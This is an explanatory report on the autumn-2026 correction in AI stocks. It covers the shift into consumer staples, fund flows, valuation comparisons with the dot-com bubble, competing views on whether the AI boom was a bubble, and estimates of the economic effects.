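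Dividends are another reason to buy consumer staples. A $100 share that pays $3 a year returns 3% even if its price doesn't change. If the price falls to $90, a new buyer earns 3.3% from the same dividend, which attracts people who want income and may slow the fall. Most AI companies pay small dividends or none, so their shareholders' returns depend almost entirely on the share price.

A steady dividend also makes a staples share resemble a bond, so rising interest rates can hurt it. Rates may have affected the timing of the rally. Staples made most of their gains in October, and by 5 November the ten-year Treasury yield had fallen to its lowest level in nearly two months. Yields climbed again in November, and staples gained much less.

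MarketWatch suggested on 20 October that other safe investments had lost some of their appeal. Governments and AI companies were selling so many bonds that buyers had grown wary, and silver had fallen by roughly half from its record. The point about bonds soon looked weaker. *U.S. ETF inflows hit $202B for second straight month* (Randall, 2026) reports that US bond ETFs took in a record $71 billion in October. *ETFs Felt the Sting of Nvidia’s Volatility in November* (Paoli, 2026) reports that bonds also cushioned losses on stocks in October and November.

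Steady sales don't guarantee a steady share price. By 23 June 2026, Campbell's shares had fallen 23% since the start of the year and by more than half over five years. They rose 4.5% that day, as investors sold chip stocks and staples became the S&P 500's best-performing sector. StockStory's *Campbell's, The Marzetti Company, and Colgate-Palmolive Shares Skyrocket* (2026) called such a one-day rotation fragile, and AI stocks later reached new records.

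### Staples gained in October and mostly held their ground in November

The next table shows October and November separately, and its last column compounds the two months. The staples figures are for the Consumer Staples Select Sector SPDR fund (XLP), which holds the staples companies in the S&P 500. They come from EconoTimes' *Consumer Staples Fund Beat the S&P 500 by 11.88 Percentage Points* (2026) and *Clorox Leads Cited Consumer-Staples Stocks in November; Philip Morris Falls* (2026). The Nasdaq-100's October figure comes from EconoTimes' *Cramer Points to Four Staples Stocks as Tech Shares Lose Ground* (2026), and Randall gives the November figures for both indexes.

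| | October | November | Both months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staples fund (XLP) | +10.9% | +2.0% | +13% |
| S&P 500 | −0.9% | −3.1% | −4% |
| Nasdaq-100 | Almost −7% | −4.7% | −11% |

These returns put staples about 24 points ahead of the Nasdaq-100, in line with Jakab's figure. Staples' own gain accounted for 13 of those points. It accounted for only about a third of their lead over the chip index, which lost about a quarter of its value over the two months.

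An investor who switched from a Nasdaq-100 fund to a staples fund at the end of September made money, while one who switched at the end of October mainly avoided a loss. By October 20, staples had already risen nearly 9% for the month, well before the market's two worst days.

Consumer staples had started from a low point. In the six months before October, the sector fell 3.3% while the S&P 500 rose 16.6%, according to StockStory's *2 Consumer Stocks with Promising Prospects and 1 We Turn Down* (2026). With October and November included, staples gained about 9% over eight months and the S&P 500 about 12%, so staples still trailed the index slightly even after the rally and the correction.

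Staples were not October's best sector either. Energy shares rose more. Many other companies outside AI must also have gained, because the S&P 500 fell less than 1% while AI shares dropped sharply. Bianco's 41 AI companies made up 48.68% of the index that month. If they fell 7%, like the Nasdaq-100, the rest of the index must have risen by about 5%:

(−0.94% + 0.4868 × 7%) / 0.5132 ≈ 4.8%

If the AI companies fell only 5%, the others rose about 3%. Either way, staples did much better than the typical company outside AI.

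In November, the gains outside AI mostly disappeared. Paoli reports that funds of medium-sized US companies lost 1.1%, funds of small ones lost 1.7%, and health care and energy funds fell after ten strong months. Consumer staples still rose, which was unusual.

Returns varied widely within the sector. In November, Clorox gained 26% and the cigarette company Philip Morris lost 12%. Philip Morris's competitor Altria, however, was among the best performers over the whole period. An investor who bought one or two staples companies for safety could have done far better or worse than the fund.

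### Every share sold has a buyer

Trading alone can't literally move money out of AI stocks and into staples, though news reports often describe it that way. When someone sells an Nvidia share for $150, someone else pays $150 for it, so as much money enters Nvidia shares as leaves them. If the seller then buys Procter & Gamble shares, the cash goes to whoever sold them.

A stock falls when people will trade it only at a lower price. If Nvidia closes at $150 and the next buyer offers only $140 after bad news overnight, every shareholder is $10 a share poorer, including those who didn't trade. Nobody has received that $10. On 5 November Nvidia lost $447 billion of market value in this way, far more than any amount fund investors moved that week.

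A large move from technology to staples by one group of investors would show up in fund flows as withdrawals from technology funds and deposits in staples funds. If savers moved $1 billion this way, the technology fund's manager would have to sell technology shares and the staples fund's manager would have to buy staples shares. Other investors would take the opposite side of both trades, so the flows would show only a transfer between groups of investors.

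Published figures show money going into technology funds for most of the correction. The October row below comes from Reuters' *Investors pull money from US equity funds ahead of earnings reports* (2026), and the next row comes from Reuters' *Demand for European funds boosts global equity fund inflows to seven-week high* (2026). The last two rows come from Randall's *ETF market surges past $15 trillion in a selloff-driven week* (2026) and Faisal's *Investors Yanked $30.6 Billion From US Stock Funds* (2026).

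| Week ending | Funds counted | Technology funds | Some other sectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 October | US funds | +$4.5 billion | Financials −$0.7 billion; health care −$0.7 billion |
| 11 November | Funds worldwide | +$2.6 billion | Health care +$0.8 billion; industrials −$1.1 billion |
| 20 November | US ETFs | +$4.0 billion | Industrials −$2.3 billion; energy −$2.0 billion; health care −$1.6 billion |
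| 25 November | US funds | −$9.3 billion | Health care −$2.4 billion; industrials −$2.3 billion |

The Nasdaq-100 fell 10.5% in the week to 20 November, and buyers of technology ETFs treated the low prices as an opportunity. Investors also withdrew money from health care, which many people consider as defensive as staples.

The $9.3 billion withdrawal in the last row is the clearest sign that fund investors were giving up on technology. That row also includes the rally of 23 November, so some investors may have sold because prices had recovered a little. The two November weeks overlap on the 19th and 20th, and the two data providers count different sets of funds. Investors in a fund that specializes in memory-chip companies had started pulling out earlier. They withdrew $2.6 billion in November, the fund's fourth month of withdrawals in a row.

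Consumer staples are not among the sectors the reports list as having the largest flows. In the week to 11 November, financial funds made the list with deposits of $820 million worldwide, so staples funds probably took in less. Investors seeking safety put much more into government debt. US Treasury ETFs took in $13.1 billion in November, and deposits in funds of very short-term bonds rose from $2.8 billion to $9.8 billion.

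Stock index ETFs took in $145 billion in November, up from $100.5 billion in October, while the market fell. Randall reports that TD Securities, the bank that compiled the figures, cautioned that not all of this was new money. Some investors were selling individual shares at a loss to reduce their taxes and buying a fund in their place. Someone who replaced Nvidia shares with an S&P 500 fund would have ended up with less money in AI and slightly more in consumer staples without deciding to buy staples.

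Hedge funds were net sellers of staples in the week to 12 November, according to Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds sell US equities for second week as technology positions unwind*, which cites Goldman Sachs data on the bank's hedge fund clients. The funds were net sellers in eight of the market's 11 sectors. They sold technology most heavily, and staples were also among the sectors they sold most. They had $1.50 invested in technology shares for every $1 they had bet against them, down from $2.14 in June and the lowest ratio since 2016.

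Hedge funds may have been taking profits after staples' October gains, and one week is a short sample. But according to the same report, long-only investors, who don't bet against shares, sold Nvidia and bought hyperscalers and other large technology companies, so at least some of the investors selling Nvidia were moving into other AI stocks.

### Ben Emons and the "toothpaste rally"

Ben Emons, founder of the research firm FedWatch Advisors, nicknamed the rally a "toothpaste rally" in a note of 29 November. As Lichtenberg summarizes it, a toothpaste rally occurs when market leadership shifts to companies whose products people buy in any economy, and those companies' valuations rise even though their growth isn't speeding up.

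A share price can rise because expected profits rise or because investors pay more for the same profits. Suppose a soap maker expects to earn $5 a share and its shares cost $110, or 22 times earnings. If investors decide that reliable profits are worth 24 times earnings, the price rises 9% to $120 with no change in expected profits, and the gain lasts only as long as investors hold that view.

Emons also wrote, "Markets have already done much of the central bank's tightening." He estimated that financial conditions, meaning how hard or expensive it is to raise money, had tightened by about 137 basis points since Kevin Warsh's Jackson Hole speech in August, and he thought the economic data justified only about 42. The Federal Reserve had raised its target rate by just 25 basis points over that time.

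Emons estimates that this will slow US economic growth by 0.5 to 0.9 percentage points over the next four quarters, mostly in 2027 because tighter money takes time to reduce spending. If the economy would otherwise have grown 2%, it would grow 1.1% to 1.5%. That is a clear slowdown but not a recession, and he gives no odds of one. He is betting that the Fed will eventually change direction and cut rates, with short-term rates falling faster than long-term ones.

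The estimate gives investors a reason to own staples, since a weaker economy would hurt most other companies more. But it depends heavily on the 42 points that Emons considers justified, and with inflation so far above the Fed's target, other economists could defend a very different number. Measures of financial tightening usually include share prices. If his does, some of the 137 points come from the AI selloff itself and are not a separate warning about the economy.

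### Which was more expensive, staples or technology?

On 20 October the S&P 500's consumer staples sector traded at 23.8 times expected earnings and its technology sector at 19.8 times, according to MarketWatch, which used FactSet data. Staples had just replaced technology as the index's most expensive sector by this measure, a position technology had long held.

*Fortune*'s account of Emons's note gives the opposite impression, that technology was the more expensive group. Emons found that the gap between the two groups' forward multiples was the widest since 1998. Lichtenberg introduces this finding by saying that investors last paid so much more for technology than for consumer staples in 1999, when Warren Buffett was warning about the stock market. That comparison is *Fortune*'s own, and its summary of the note doesn't say which group Emons found more expensive.

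In early 2000 technology shares traded at more than 40 times expected profits, roughly twice the multiple for staples, which made the gap 20 points or more. At a multiple of 19.8, technology could not have been more expensive than staples by the widest margin since 1998. Emons's finding makes sense only if staples were the more expensive group, unless he was comparing a very different selection of companies.

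The gap probably widened in the weeks between MarketWatch's article and Emons's note. Technology shares fell over those weeks, while staples rose roughly another 4% by the end of November. If profit forecasts stayed the same, that rise would take the staples multiple to between 24 and 25.

Technology's lower multiple depends on profit forecasts based on continued AI construction, so it doesn't prove that technology was the better bargain. If profits turn out 17% lower than forecast, technology was trading at about 23.8 times earnings on 20 October, the same as staples. Profit forecasts for a staples company such as a toothpaste maker are much less likely to be that far wrong.

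### How staples did after the dot-com peak

After technology shares peaked in March 2000, consumer staples protected investors well but didn't make them much money. The table gives yearly returns, including dividends, for the S&P 500 and two of its sectors.

| | Staples | Technology | S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | +17% | −41% | −9% |
| 2001 | −6% | −26% | −12% |
| 2002 | −4% | −37% | −22% |
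| All three years | +5% | −73% | −38% |

An investor who put $100 into staples at the end of 1999 had about $105 three years later, while $100 in technology had become $27. Nearly all of that 78-point difference came from the collapse in technology. Short-term government debt did better than staples, returning more than 10% over the same period.

Staples made all their gains in the first year, then fell less than the market in 2001 and 2002. So far in autumn 2026, they have followed a similar pattern but faster, with a strong first month and a much weaker second, though two months are far too few to say whether this will continue.

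Staples were badly out of favor before the 2000 rally. On 7 March 2000, three days before the Nasdaq's peak, Procter & Gamble lost about 30% of its value in a day after warning that its profits would be lower than expected. Many staples shares were therefore cheap compared with technology when investors turned to them. In 2026 staples had also lagged for months, but less than three weeks of buying made them the most expensive sector in the S&P 500. Investors who buy them now hoping to repeat the gains of 2000 are paying a much higher relative price.

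### The case that staples had become too expensive

Most of the argument that consumer staples were expensive rests on Walmart and Costco. On 20 October, Walmart traded at about 42 times expected earnings and Costco at about 48, although analysts expected their profits to grow far more slowly than those of technology companies. They are the largest companies in the sector, so they raise its average valuation considerably.

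A rough calculation shows how much Walmart and Costco raise the sector's multiple. At a multiple of 23.8, $100 invested across the sector buys $4.20 of expected profit. If the two companies make up a third of the sector's value, $33 of that money goes to them and buys only about $0.74 of profit. The other $67 buys $3.46, a multiple of about 19. On that assumption, the rest of the sector traded at about the same multiple as the average technology company. Hackett similarly thought the rally had made some leading companies, and arguably the whole sector, "less cheap, not universally overvalued".

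The most expensive shares are vulnerable to disappointing results. Walmart trades at 42 times expected earnings, so its expected profit equals 2.4% of its share price, about half the yield on a ten-year Treasury bond. Its buyers are counting on many years of growth, as buyers of AI stocks were. Hackett warned that such shares could fall if inflation raised companies' costs, shoppers switched to cheaper products or earnings missed forecasts. If the sector's price-to-earnings ratio dropped from 23.8 to 20 and its profits stayed the same, its shares would fall 16%, more than they gained in October and November.

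Even a recession might not justify much higher prices for consumer staples. In the first year after the last four recessions began, staples gained nearly 6% on average, according to figures in MarketWatch's article. This time, staples had already gained more than twice as much in two months, without a recession. Investors who bought them for protection in December did so after prices had risen.

Analysts at the research firm SentimenTrader were more hopeful. At the start of October, fewer than 10% of staples shares were above their average price of the previous 50 days. Within just over two weeks, more than two thirds were. After ten similar earlier shifts, staples were almost never lower five months later. The breadth is encouraging because it means the gains didn't come from Walmart and Costco alone. But ten cases is a small sample, and share prices rise over most five-month periods anyway.

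A lasting recovery in AI stocks could push down staples stocks even if nothing goes wrong at the staples companies. Staples stocks fell on 1 December while AI stocks rallied.

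## Was this a bubble bursting or an ordinary correction?

In early December 2026 it was too soon to tell. The Nasdaq Composite was 12.4% below its record. It has fallen further than that both during long booms and at the start of the dot-com crash. Investors had probably paid too much for some AI companies, especially neoclouds, but there was little sign yet of a self-reinforcing collapse, in which falling share prices force companies to cancel orders and the lost orders push share prices down further.

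### What counts as a bubble

In a bubble, people pay far more for shares than future profits can reasonably justify, often because they expect to sell to someone else at a still higher price. Cisco, which makes equipment that directs internet traffic, is a clear example in hindsight. Its shares closed at about $80 in late March 2000. Cisco paid no dividend over the next ten years, so a buyer who wanted a return of 9% a year needed the price to reach about $189:

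80 × 1.09¹⁰ ≈ 189

In March 2010 Cisco's shares traded at around $26, although the company was by then much larger and more profitable than in 2000. Investors who bought the shares in 2000 were right about the internet but paid too much.

Nobody could have made that comparison in 2000, so researchers also use tests based on prices. Christian Stolborg and Robin Greenwood studied "boom-bust" stocks in the United States since 1980. Klement lists their criteria in *If people talk about a bubble, it's unlikely to crash soon*. The stock must have more than doubled over both the past 12 months and the past six, and still be rising. Its price must be more than five times yearly sales or book value (assets minus debts) per share. Then it must fall by at least 50% within 24 months.

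For shares that peaked in October 2026, that period runs until October 2028. Some well-known AI stocks would probably not qualify even if they fell much further. *Wall Street's Loudest Voices Split on Whether the AI Trade Is Finished* (Thoelcke, 2026) reports that on 6 November Nvidia was up 1.8% for the year after falling 20.8% in a month, which implies that its gain for the year had been only about 29% a month earlier. Nebius, which nearly tripled in nine months and then lost 64%, comes much closer to qualifying.

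A steep rise in stock prices doesn't always end in a crash. Planet Money's *Are we in an AI bubble?* reports that Greenwood and his colleagues also looked for every possible bubble in US market history. About half turned out not to be bubbles, including a rise in the late 1970s in which health care stocks more than doubled.

People who argued about an AI bubble in autumn 2026 were often making different claims:

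| Claim | What would support it | Evidence by early December |
|---|---|---|
| Prices were too high in October | AI profits over the next several years are too small to justify them | Weak for the largest companies, stronger for neoclouds and Oracle |
| Prices are returning gradually to sustainable levels | Shares fall or stagnate for a year or more while AI companies keep growing | Consistent with prices so far, but two months is too short a period |
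| A self-feeding collapse has begun | Hyperscalers cut spending, suppliers' profits fall and sound borrowers can't get loans | Hyperscalers still planned to spend more, and most could borrow easily |

Someone can believe that prices were too high without expecting a collapse, and many analysts did.

### Statistical tests gave conflicting answers

Some economists look for prices that rise faster and faster. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) explains the usual method, which fits an equation to past prices. In simplified form:

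change in price = constant + β × previous price + noise

Researchers often use the logarithm of the price, so a stock that grows by a steady 1% a month has a β of zero. If β is clearly above zero, growth speeds up as the price climbs, which economists call explosive growth. For example, a stock might gain 1% one month, 2% the next and 4% the month after.

*Technology Fundamentals and False Bubble Detection* (2026) applied a standard version of the test to the Nasdaq's monthly prices from 1975 to 2025 and found explosive growth late in the dot-com boom but none between 2020 and 2025. *Is There an AI Bubble?* (2026) applied a different, more selective test to individual companies and found explosive growth since 2022 in Alphabet and almost every chip stock. Both results could be correct, because explosive growth in one industry may not show up in the index. Both papers date from April 2026,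 so neither covers the final climb to the October record.

A larger problem is that profits can grow explosively too, as *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* points out. Nvidia's revenue more than doubled in a year, so its share price could have risen at an accelerating rate without anyone overpaying.

### The case that the selling was overdone

Those who thought the selling had gone too far mostly pointed to profits. On 5 November the CNBC host Jim Cramer rejected the comparison with 2000, "when hundreds of worthless companies were bid up insanely". He said Nvidia's shares cost less than 12 times the next year's expected earnings and would prove a bargain. That is a low multiple for a company growing so fast, but it would double if Nvidia earned half what analysts expected.

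Louis Navellier, editor of the newsletter *Growth Investor*, called the 5 November fall "machine selling, totally irrational". *Why the AI Selloff Got It Wrong* (Remsburg, 2026) gives Navellier's reasons. The governor-elect of Texas had campaigned on pausing approvals for new data centers, but reportedly said projects with permits could finish. Navellier thought this would cover sites opening in 2027 and well into 2028. He also said no analysts had cut their forecasts.

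Navellier sells stock recommendations, so he has a financial interest in optimism about stocks, and the article quoting him also promoted his next presentation. The quick rebound after 5 November supports his view of that day. But the absence of forecast cuts three days after an election is weak evidence, because analysts usually wait for news from companies before changing their forecasts.

On 20 November Benedicte Lowe, a strategist at the French bank BNP Paribas, described "panic selling" by people unsure whether excitement about AI had already peaked. Panic selling is common in ordinary corrections as well as in crashes. Lichtenberg quoted others that day who were more openly reassuring. Binky Chadha of Deutsche Bank called the market "very oversold", and David Kelly of JPMorgan Asset Management said a technology correction was overdue. Chris Larkin of the online broker E*Trade thought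 the fall was "highly sentiment driven". Their employers earn money by managing investments or handling trades, so they generally benefit when clients stay in the market.

Larkin added that only five of the 15 corrections from record highs since 1983 had become bear markets. E*Trade's own March 2025 study counts five of 14. Odds of roughly one in three are hardly comforting, and they don't show whether a bubble burst, because bear markets can have other causes, as the S&P 500's did in the 2020 pandemic.

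Adam Turnquist of the brokerage LPL Financial had been less hopeful on 5 November, telling Reuters that volatility had "not yet reached the capitulation or contrarian extremes" associated with past turning points. Capitulation means that the last reluctant holders give up and sell, leaving few sellers. The Nasdaq fell another 7% by 20 November. Even then, the VIX volatility index was about 36, well below its closes above 50 in April 2025 and above 80 in March 2020. Lowe's and Turnquist's remarks are consistent because they describe different days and because investors can panic without reaching those extremes.

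### The case for a slower boom

In a note of 6 November, Vicky Redwood of the research firm Capital Economics gave the most detailed forecast of a gradual decline. She expected AI investment to grow more slowly in 2027 and fall by around 10% in 2028 (Ma, 2026, *Stocks will tumble much further as AI investment will slow next year*). She also expected the S&P 500 to be 17% below its October peak by the end of 2027, and technology indexes to fall much further.

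That puts the S&P 500 at about 6,490, roughly 11% below its close on 4 December 2026. Shareholders would have had a poor 15 months, but the decline would not be a bear market if the index never went lower. Redwood did not expect spending to collapse abruptly, because hyperscalers would keep replacing old equipment and competing for the lead in AI.

She calculated that AI companies' yearly revenue from outside customers would have to grow tenfold by 2030 to justify forecasts of continued high spending. Over four years, that means growth of about 78% a year:

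1.78⁴ ≈ 10

Some companies were growing faster than that in 2026. Google Cloud's revenue had doubled in a year, and OpenAI's had almost tripled. But by 2030 the industry would have to add more than four times its 2026 revenue in a single year. Redwood thought this was possible only if AI displaced existing businesses and workers far more quickly than it had so far.

Brad Conger, chief investment officer of the investment firm Hirtle & Co., agreed that investors had expected too much. In Institutional Investor's *The AI Trade Has Lost Its Mania*, he blamed "mania and animal spirits" for the earlier enthusiasm. He traced the selloff to early October, when several AI and data center companies delayed or withdrew their share offerings. Investors first moved into chipmakers, then into hyperscalers, which seemed safer, and finally sold those too.

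Conger also said, "I don't think a single fundamental part of the story has changed." That was easier to believe on 24 November than on 4 December, after the report that OpenAI's sales had stalled.

Paul O'Brien, a trustee of Wyoming's $14 billion public pension fund, saw no AI bubble yet. He pointed out that even old AI chips were becoming more expensive to rent, which suggests real demand. But he thought nobody could know when AI would produce its economic benefits, so nobody could have much confidence in share prices. On that view, large swings are normal for AI stocks and are weak evidence of whether they are overpriced.

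Much of the disagreement is about how quickly spending can change. Timna Tanners, who covers metals and mining at Wells Fargo, called current data center spending "pretty sticky" and thought the real test would come in 2028. Skanda Amarnath, an economic policy analyst, argued that AI investment tends to be "on or off". If he is right, Redwood's mild 10% decline is less likely than either continued growth or a much deeper cut. He still described the current period as a boom.

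### The case that the bubble was bursting

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thought the generative AI business was already failing. In *The great Generative AI unraveling* (2026), he argues that developers build similar products with similar methods, so competition pushes down their prices while training costs keep rising. He cites a report that Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models cost $10 billion to develop.

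OpenAI was indeed unprofitable, but Anthropic's share price suggested that investors still expected at least one developer to make a great deal of money. Marcus's warnings about AI's finances go back to August 2023, and even after the correction the Nasdaq was about 75% higher than it was then. Both he and the optimists have reputations at stake in the outcome.

Owen Lamont, an economist at the investment firm Acadian, had said "not yet" in January when people asked whether AI was a bubble. By 18 November he put the chance at 70%, according to *‘70% chance’ we’re already in an AI bubble* (Lichtenberg, 2026). He looks for four signs: high valuations, a widespread belief that expensive shares will keep rising, a rush of new investors and heavy sales of new shares. The share sales had become much more visible during 2026. These sales are a sign because companies know their own prospects better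 than outsiders do and have a good reason to sell shares when the price is too high.

But companies also sell shares because they need money to build, and Alphabet and Anthropic both had huge construction or computing bills. Anthropic's shares were 45% above their offer price by early December, which does not usually happen when insiders have sold at the top.

The highest published estimate came from economists at London Business School and the University of Cambridge, who put the probability of an AI bubble at 97% as of September. Their index stood at 94% before the dot-com crash. *New research suggests AI bubble bursting and to expect major market collapse* (Grotteria and Othen, 2026) told business leaders to prepare for a crash. *Academics Say AI Bubble May Be Bursting at This Exact Moment* (Wilkins, 2026) describes the method. A language model searched 796,000 articles from *The Economist*,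 covering 170 years, and scored the roughly 468,000 that substantively discussed financial markets. The researchers used these scores to estimate the chance of a bubble.

*AI Bubble Odds as High as 97%, Study Finds* (The Intellectualist, 2026) reports that two other statistical methods in the same research gave odds of only about 40%. Because the estimate ranges from 40% to 97% depending on the method, neither number deserves much confidence. The estimates also don't give the chance of an imminent crash. The researchers found that the press often "cries wolf", and Klement argues that even a bubble identified with certainty may not burst soon.

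### How the boom compared with the dot-com boom

AI companies were more profitable than the leading companies of 2000, and their shares were cheaper relative to profits. They compared less favorably on debt and on the amount raised by selling shares.

| | Dot-com boom | AI boom |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500's forward multiple | About 25 in March 2000 | 19.5 in early September 2026 |
| Technology sector's forward multiple | More than 40 in early 2000 | 19.8 on 20 October 2026 |
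| Leading equipment supplier | Cisco, worth about $555 billion, or 29 times its yearly sales | Nvidia, worth close to $6 trillion, or 13 times its annualized sales |
| Share listings | 476 IPOs in 1999, raising about $65 billion | Two IPOs alone, SpaceX and Anthropic, raised $167 billion |
| A heavily indebted builder | WorldCom, which owed about $41 billion when it went bankrupt in 2002 | CoreWeave, which owed $46.9 billion in autumn 2026 |
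| Nasdaq two months after its record | Down about 33% | Down 12.4% |

The count of IPOs in 1999 comes from the finance professor Jay Ritter. Cisco's sales are for the year to July 2000, and Nvidia's are its latest quarterly sales multiplied by four. Consumer prices roughly doubled between 1999 and 2026. After adjusting for inflation, SpaceX and Anthropic still raised more than all the companies that went public in 1999, and WorldCom's debt was larger than CoreWeave's.

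Cramer's point about worthless companies is fair. About three quarters of the companies that went public in 1999 were losing money, and many had almost no sales. By contrast, Alphabet made an operating profit of $40.6 billion in one quarter of 2026. The AI boom has fewer worthless companies, but it depends more on a few very large companies, including OpenAI, which lost $13.5 billion in one quarter.

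Cisco was also a real business with fast-growing sales, and its history is a reason to be wary of relying on profits. Its revenue fell 30% in one quarter in early 2001, when telecom companies and internet start-ups ran out of money. Investors had valued it on forecasts from the boom, which proved wrong. That episode fits Amarnath's description of spending as either on or off. Nvidia's largest customers are much richer than Cisco's were, but some of their own expected income depends on OpenAI.

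The falls in individual stocks looked surprisingly similar. Mackintosh (2026), in *Has the AI Bubble Already Burst?*, compared seven technology companies that traded in both periods:

| | From its high to the end of 2000 | From its high to late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Intel | −60% | −64% |
| Oracle | −37% | −60% |
| Cisco | −52% | −30% |
| Micron | −63% | −53% |
| Qualcomm | −54% | −42% |
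| Seagate | −37% | −60% |
| Nvidia | −62% | −48% |

The seven companies' average loss was 52% in 2000 and 51% in 2026. They are a small sample, though, and all survived the first crash, unlike many dot-com companies. The 2026 figures also date from near the market's low. Intel fell largely because of a weak market for personal computers, which had little to do with overconfidence about AI.

Mackintosh also notes that the dot-com crash led to a recession, which hurt other industries and set off another deep selloff in 2001. The AI selloff had not led to a recession by late November.

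### Why a 12% fall cannot settle the question

After its record on 10 March 2000, the Nasdaq took two and a half years to reach its lowest point. On the way down it had three rallies of more than a third:

| Period | Nasdaq Composite | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 10 March to 23 May 2000 | 5,049 to 3,165 | −37% |
| 23 May to 17 July 2000 | 3,165 to 4,275 | +35% |
| 17 July 2000 to 4 April 2001 | 4,275 to 1,639 | −62% |
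| 4 April to 22 May 2001 | 1,639 to 2,314 | +41% |
| 22 May to 21 September 2001 | 2,314 to 1,423 | −38% |
| 21 September 2001 to 4 January 2002 | 1,423 to 2,059 | +45% |
| 4 January to 9 October 2002 | 2,059 to 1,114 | −46% |

The total loss was 78%, and the index did not pass its old record until 2015. The Nasdaq rebounded just under 10% between 20 November and 1 December 2026, much less than in any of those three rallies, so the rebound is poor evidence that the selling was over.

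The broad market was even more misleading in 2000. On 1 September, more than five months after its record, the S&P 500 was less than 1% below that peak, but it fell by almost half over the next two years. On 4 December 2026, two months after its record, the index was 6.7% below it, which was not much reassurance for investors either.

But large falls also happen well before a boom ends. Between July and October 1998 the Nasdaq lost 30%, much more than in autumn 2026. It then rose to more than three and a half times its low by March 2000. In the tariff selloff of early 2025 it fell 24% from its high, and by October 2026 it was 81% above its low in that selloff.

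Someone judging only by the size of the fall would therefore have worried more in 1998 and 2025 than in December 2026, and would have been wrong about the following year both times. The Nasdaq lost a third of its value in the first two months of the 2000 crash, so the slower fall in 2026 offers some reassurance. But that is only one case, and another crash could start more slowly.

A very large fall would not prove that investors had been foolish. Suppose a company's shares will be worth $200 each if it dominates its market and $40 each if it doesn't, and the two outcomes are equally likely. A fair price today is $120. If the company fails to dominate, the price drops by two thirds, even though $120 was sensible at the time. Research described in *Is the AI stock boom heading for a dot-com reckoning?* (Randall, 2026) similarly concluded that a correction in AI shares could be severe whether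 their valuations were rational or speculative.

Company news will therefore be more useful than further price moves. If hyperscalers cut their spending plans for 2027 and analysts lower their profit forecasts for chipmakers, a self-feeding collapse will become much more likely. If spending levels off while revenue from AI customers keeps rising, Redwood's description of a slower boom will look more accurate.

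### Warnings that came early

In October 2025 the Bank of England warned that stretched share valuations were "comparable to the peak of the dotcom bubble". A Goldman Sachs report published the same day reached a different conclusion, according to *AI Bubble* by CEIBS, a business school in Shanghai.

The S&P 500 closed at about 6,754 on the day of the Bank's warning. It rose another 16% to its record a year later, and its lowest close of the correction was still 2% above that level. An investor who sold in October 2025 had gained nothing financially by early December 2026. But the Bank was describing a risk, and valuations can be dangerously high for years before prices fall.

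Later warnings were better timed. Lichtenberg reports that in early August 2026 Ray Dalio, founder of the hedge fund Bridgewater, said the AI bubble was nearing the levels of 1929 and 2000. *Stocks are in a late-stage bubble and poised to crash 21%* (Ma, 2026) quotes analysts who said in September that most of their indicators were at or close to levels that had preceded past market peaks. They expected the crash in 2027. AI stocks peaked within about two months of Dalio's warning and one month of the analysts', but so many people had predicted a fall by then that some were bound to be nearly right.

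### Why better AI doesn't guarantee good returns

In November 1999, as the dot-com boom neared its peak, *Fortune* published an article based on talks by the investor Warren Buffett. He argued that investors expected far too much from shares, and he used two older industries to show that an industry can change the world without making money for its shareholders.

Buffett's first example was cars. The United States once had at least 2,000 makes of car, but only three American carmakers survived. His other example was the country's airlines, which by his reckoning had together made no money since the dawn of aviation. Someone who predicted in 1910 that cars and planes would transform the world would have been right, but could easily have lost everything by investing in them.

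A good reply to Buffett is that buying a whole industry can work even when most of its companies fail. The *Global Investment Returns Yearbook 2026*, summarized by Cambridge Judge Business School, found that US technology shares returned 14.1% a year over 29 years, compared with 10.0% for the whole US market. At those rates, $100 grows to about $4,600 in technology and $1,600 in the market. Even someone who bought the technology sector in March 2000 and held on would be ahead of the market. But they would have sat through a loss of more than 70%, and many of the later gains came from companies that were small or did not exist in 2000.

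Competition is the main reason a useful technology can be a poor investment. Suppose an AI system saves a law firm $1 million a year and costs its developer $200,000 a year to run. If only one developer sells such a system, it can charge $900,000 and keep $700,000. If five developers sell equally good ones, they will undercut one another until the price is not far above $200,000. The system is just as useful, but the law firm now keeps most of the savings.

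Something like this may already have been happening. Conger said that the price developers charge per token, a small piece of text that their models process, had fallen considerably since June. Neoclouds were charging more for computing power. Developers can survive lower prices and higher costs if their models need less computing for each task, but then the world may also need fewer chips and data centers than investors had assumed.

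Share prices reflect the progress that investors already expect. If investors pay for a tenfold rise in a company's profits and profits rise only fivefold, the shares may lose half their value even though the company has done extremely well. Nvidia's shares lost almost half their value between 6 October and 20 November 2026, although AI models did not become less capable during that time.

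## What could the fall do to the economy and to AI development?

The fall in AI stocks will probably slow the US economy without causing a recession, unless share prices drop much further or lenders take heavy losses. Lower share prices can lead companies to invest less, households to spend less because they are poorer, and lenders that have lost money to make fewer loans. The effect on AI developers has been uneven so far. OpenAI was struggling to finish a funding round in early December, while Anthropic and the largest cloud companies had raised tens of billions of dollars during the correction.

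### Why a huge building boom added so little to GDP

In *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, the economist Jason Furman (2026) estimated that building data centers had raised US gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the country produces in a year, by about 0.3% by the third quarter of 2026. The stock market boom that came with it brought the total to about 0.6%. Both figures are small compared with the roughly $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP, that companies were spending on data centers and the equipment inside them.

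Imports explain most of the difference. Suppose a cloud company spends $100 million on a data center and $75 million of that goes to foreign factories. Investment rises by $100 million, but statisticians subtract the $75 million of imports because those goods were made abroad, so GDP rises by $25 million.

Furman assumes the same 75% import share for the whole boom, with about 90% for computers, 80% for communications equipment and 10% for construction. He counts only spending above the trend of 2015 to 2022, which had reached 1.3% of GDP:

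1.3% × 0.25 ≈ 0.3%

His estimate comes from FRB/US, a model of the economy that Federal Reserve staff use for forecasting. The model also accounts for construction workers spending their wages, which adds to GDP, and for the higher interest rates that a boom brings, which hold back housing and other investment. The result is still close to the simple calculation.

Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) found that the boom gave demand an unusually large boost in the first three quarters of 2025. This is compatible with Furman's result because much of the demand was for foreign equipment. For the same reason, other countries would bear much of the damage if the boom ended. Neil Shearing of Capital Economics expects Taiwan and South Korea to be hurt more than the United States, according to EconoTimes' *Capital Economics Says AI Pullback Could Slow U.S. Growth Without Recession* (2026).

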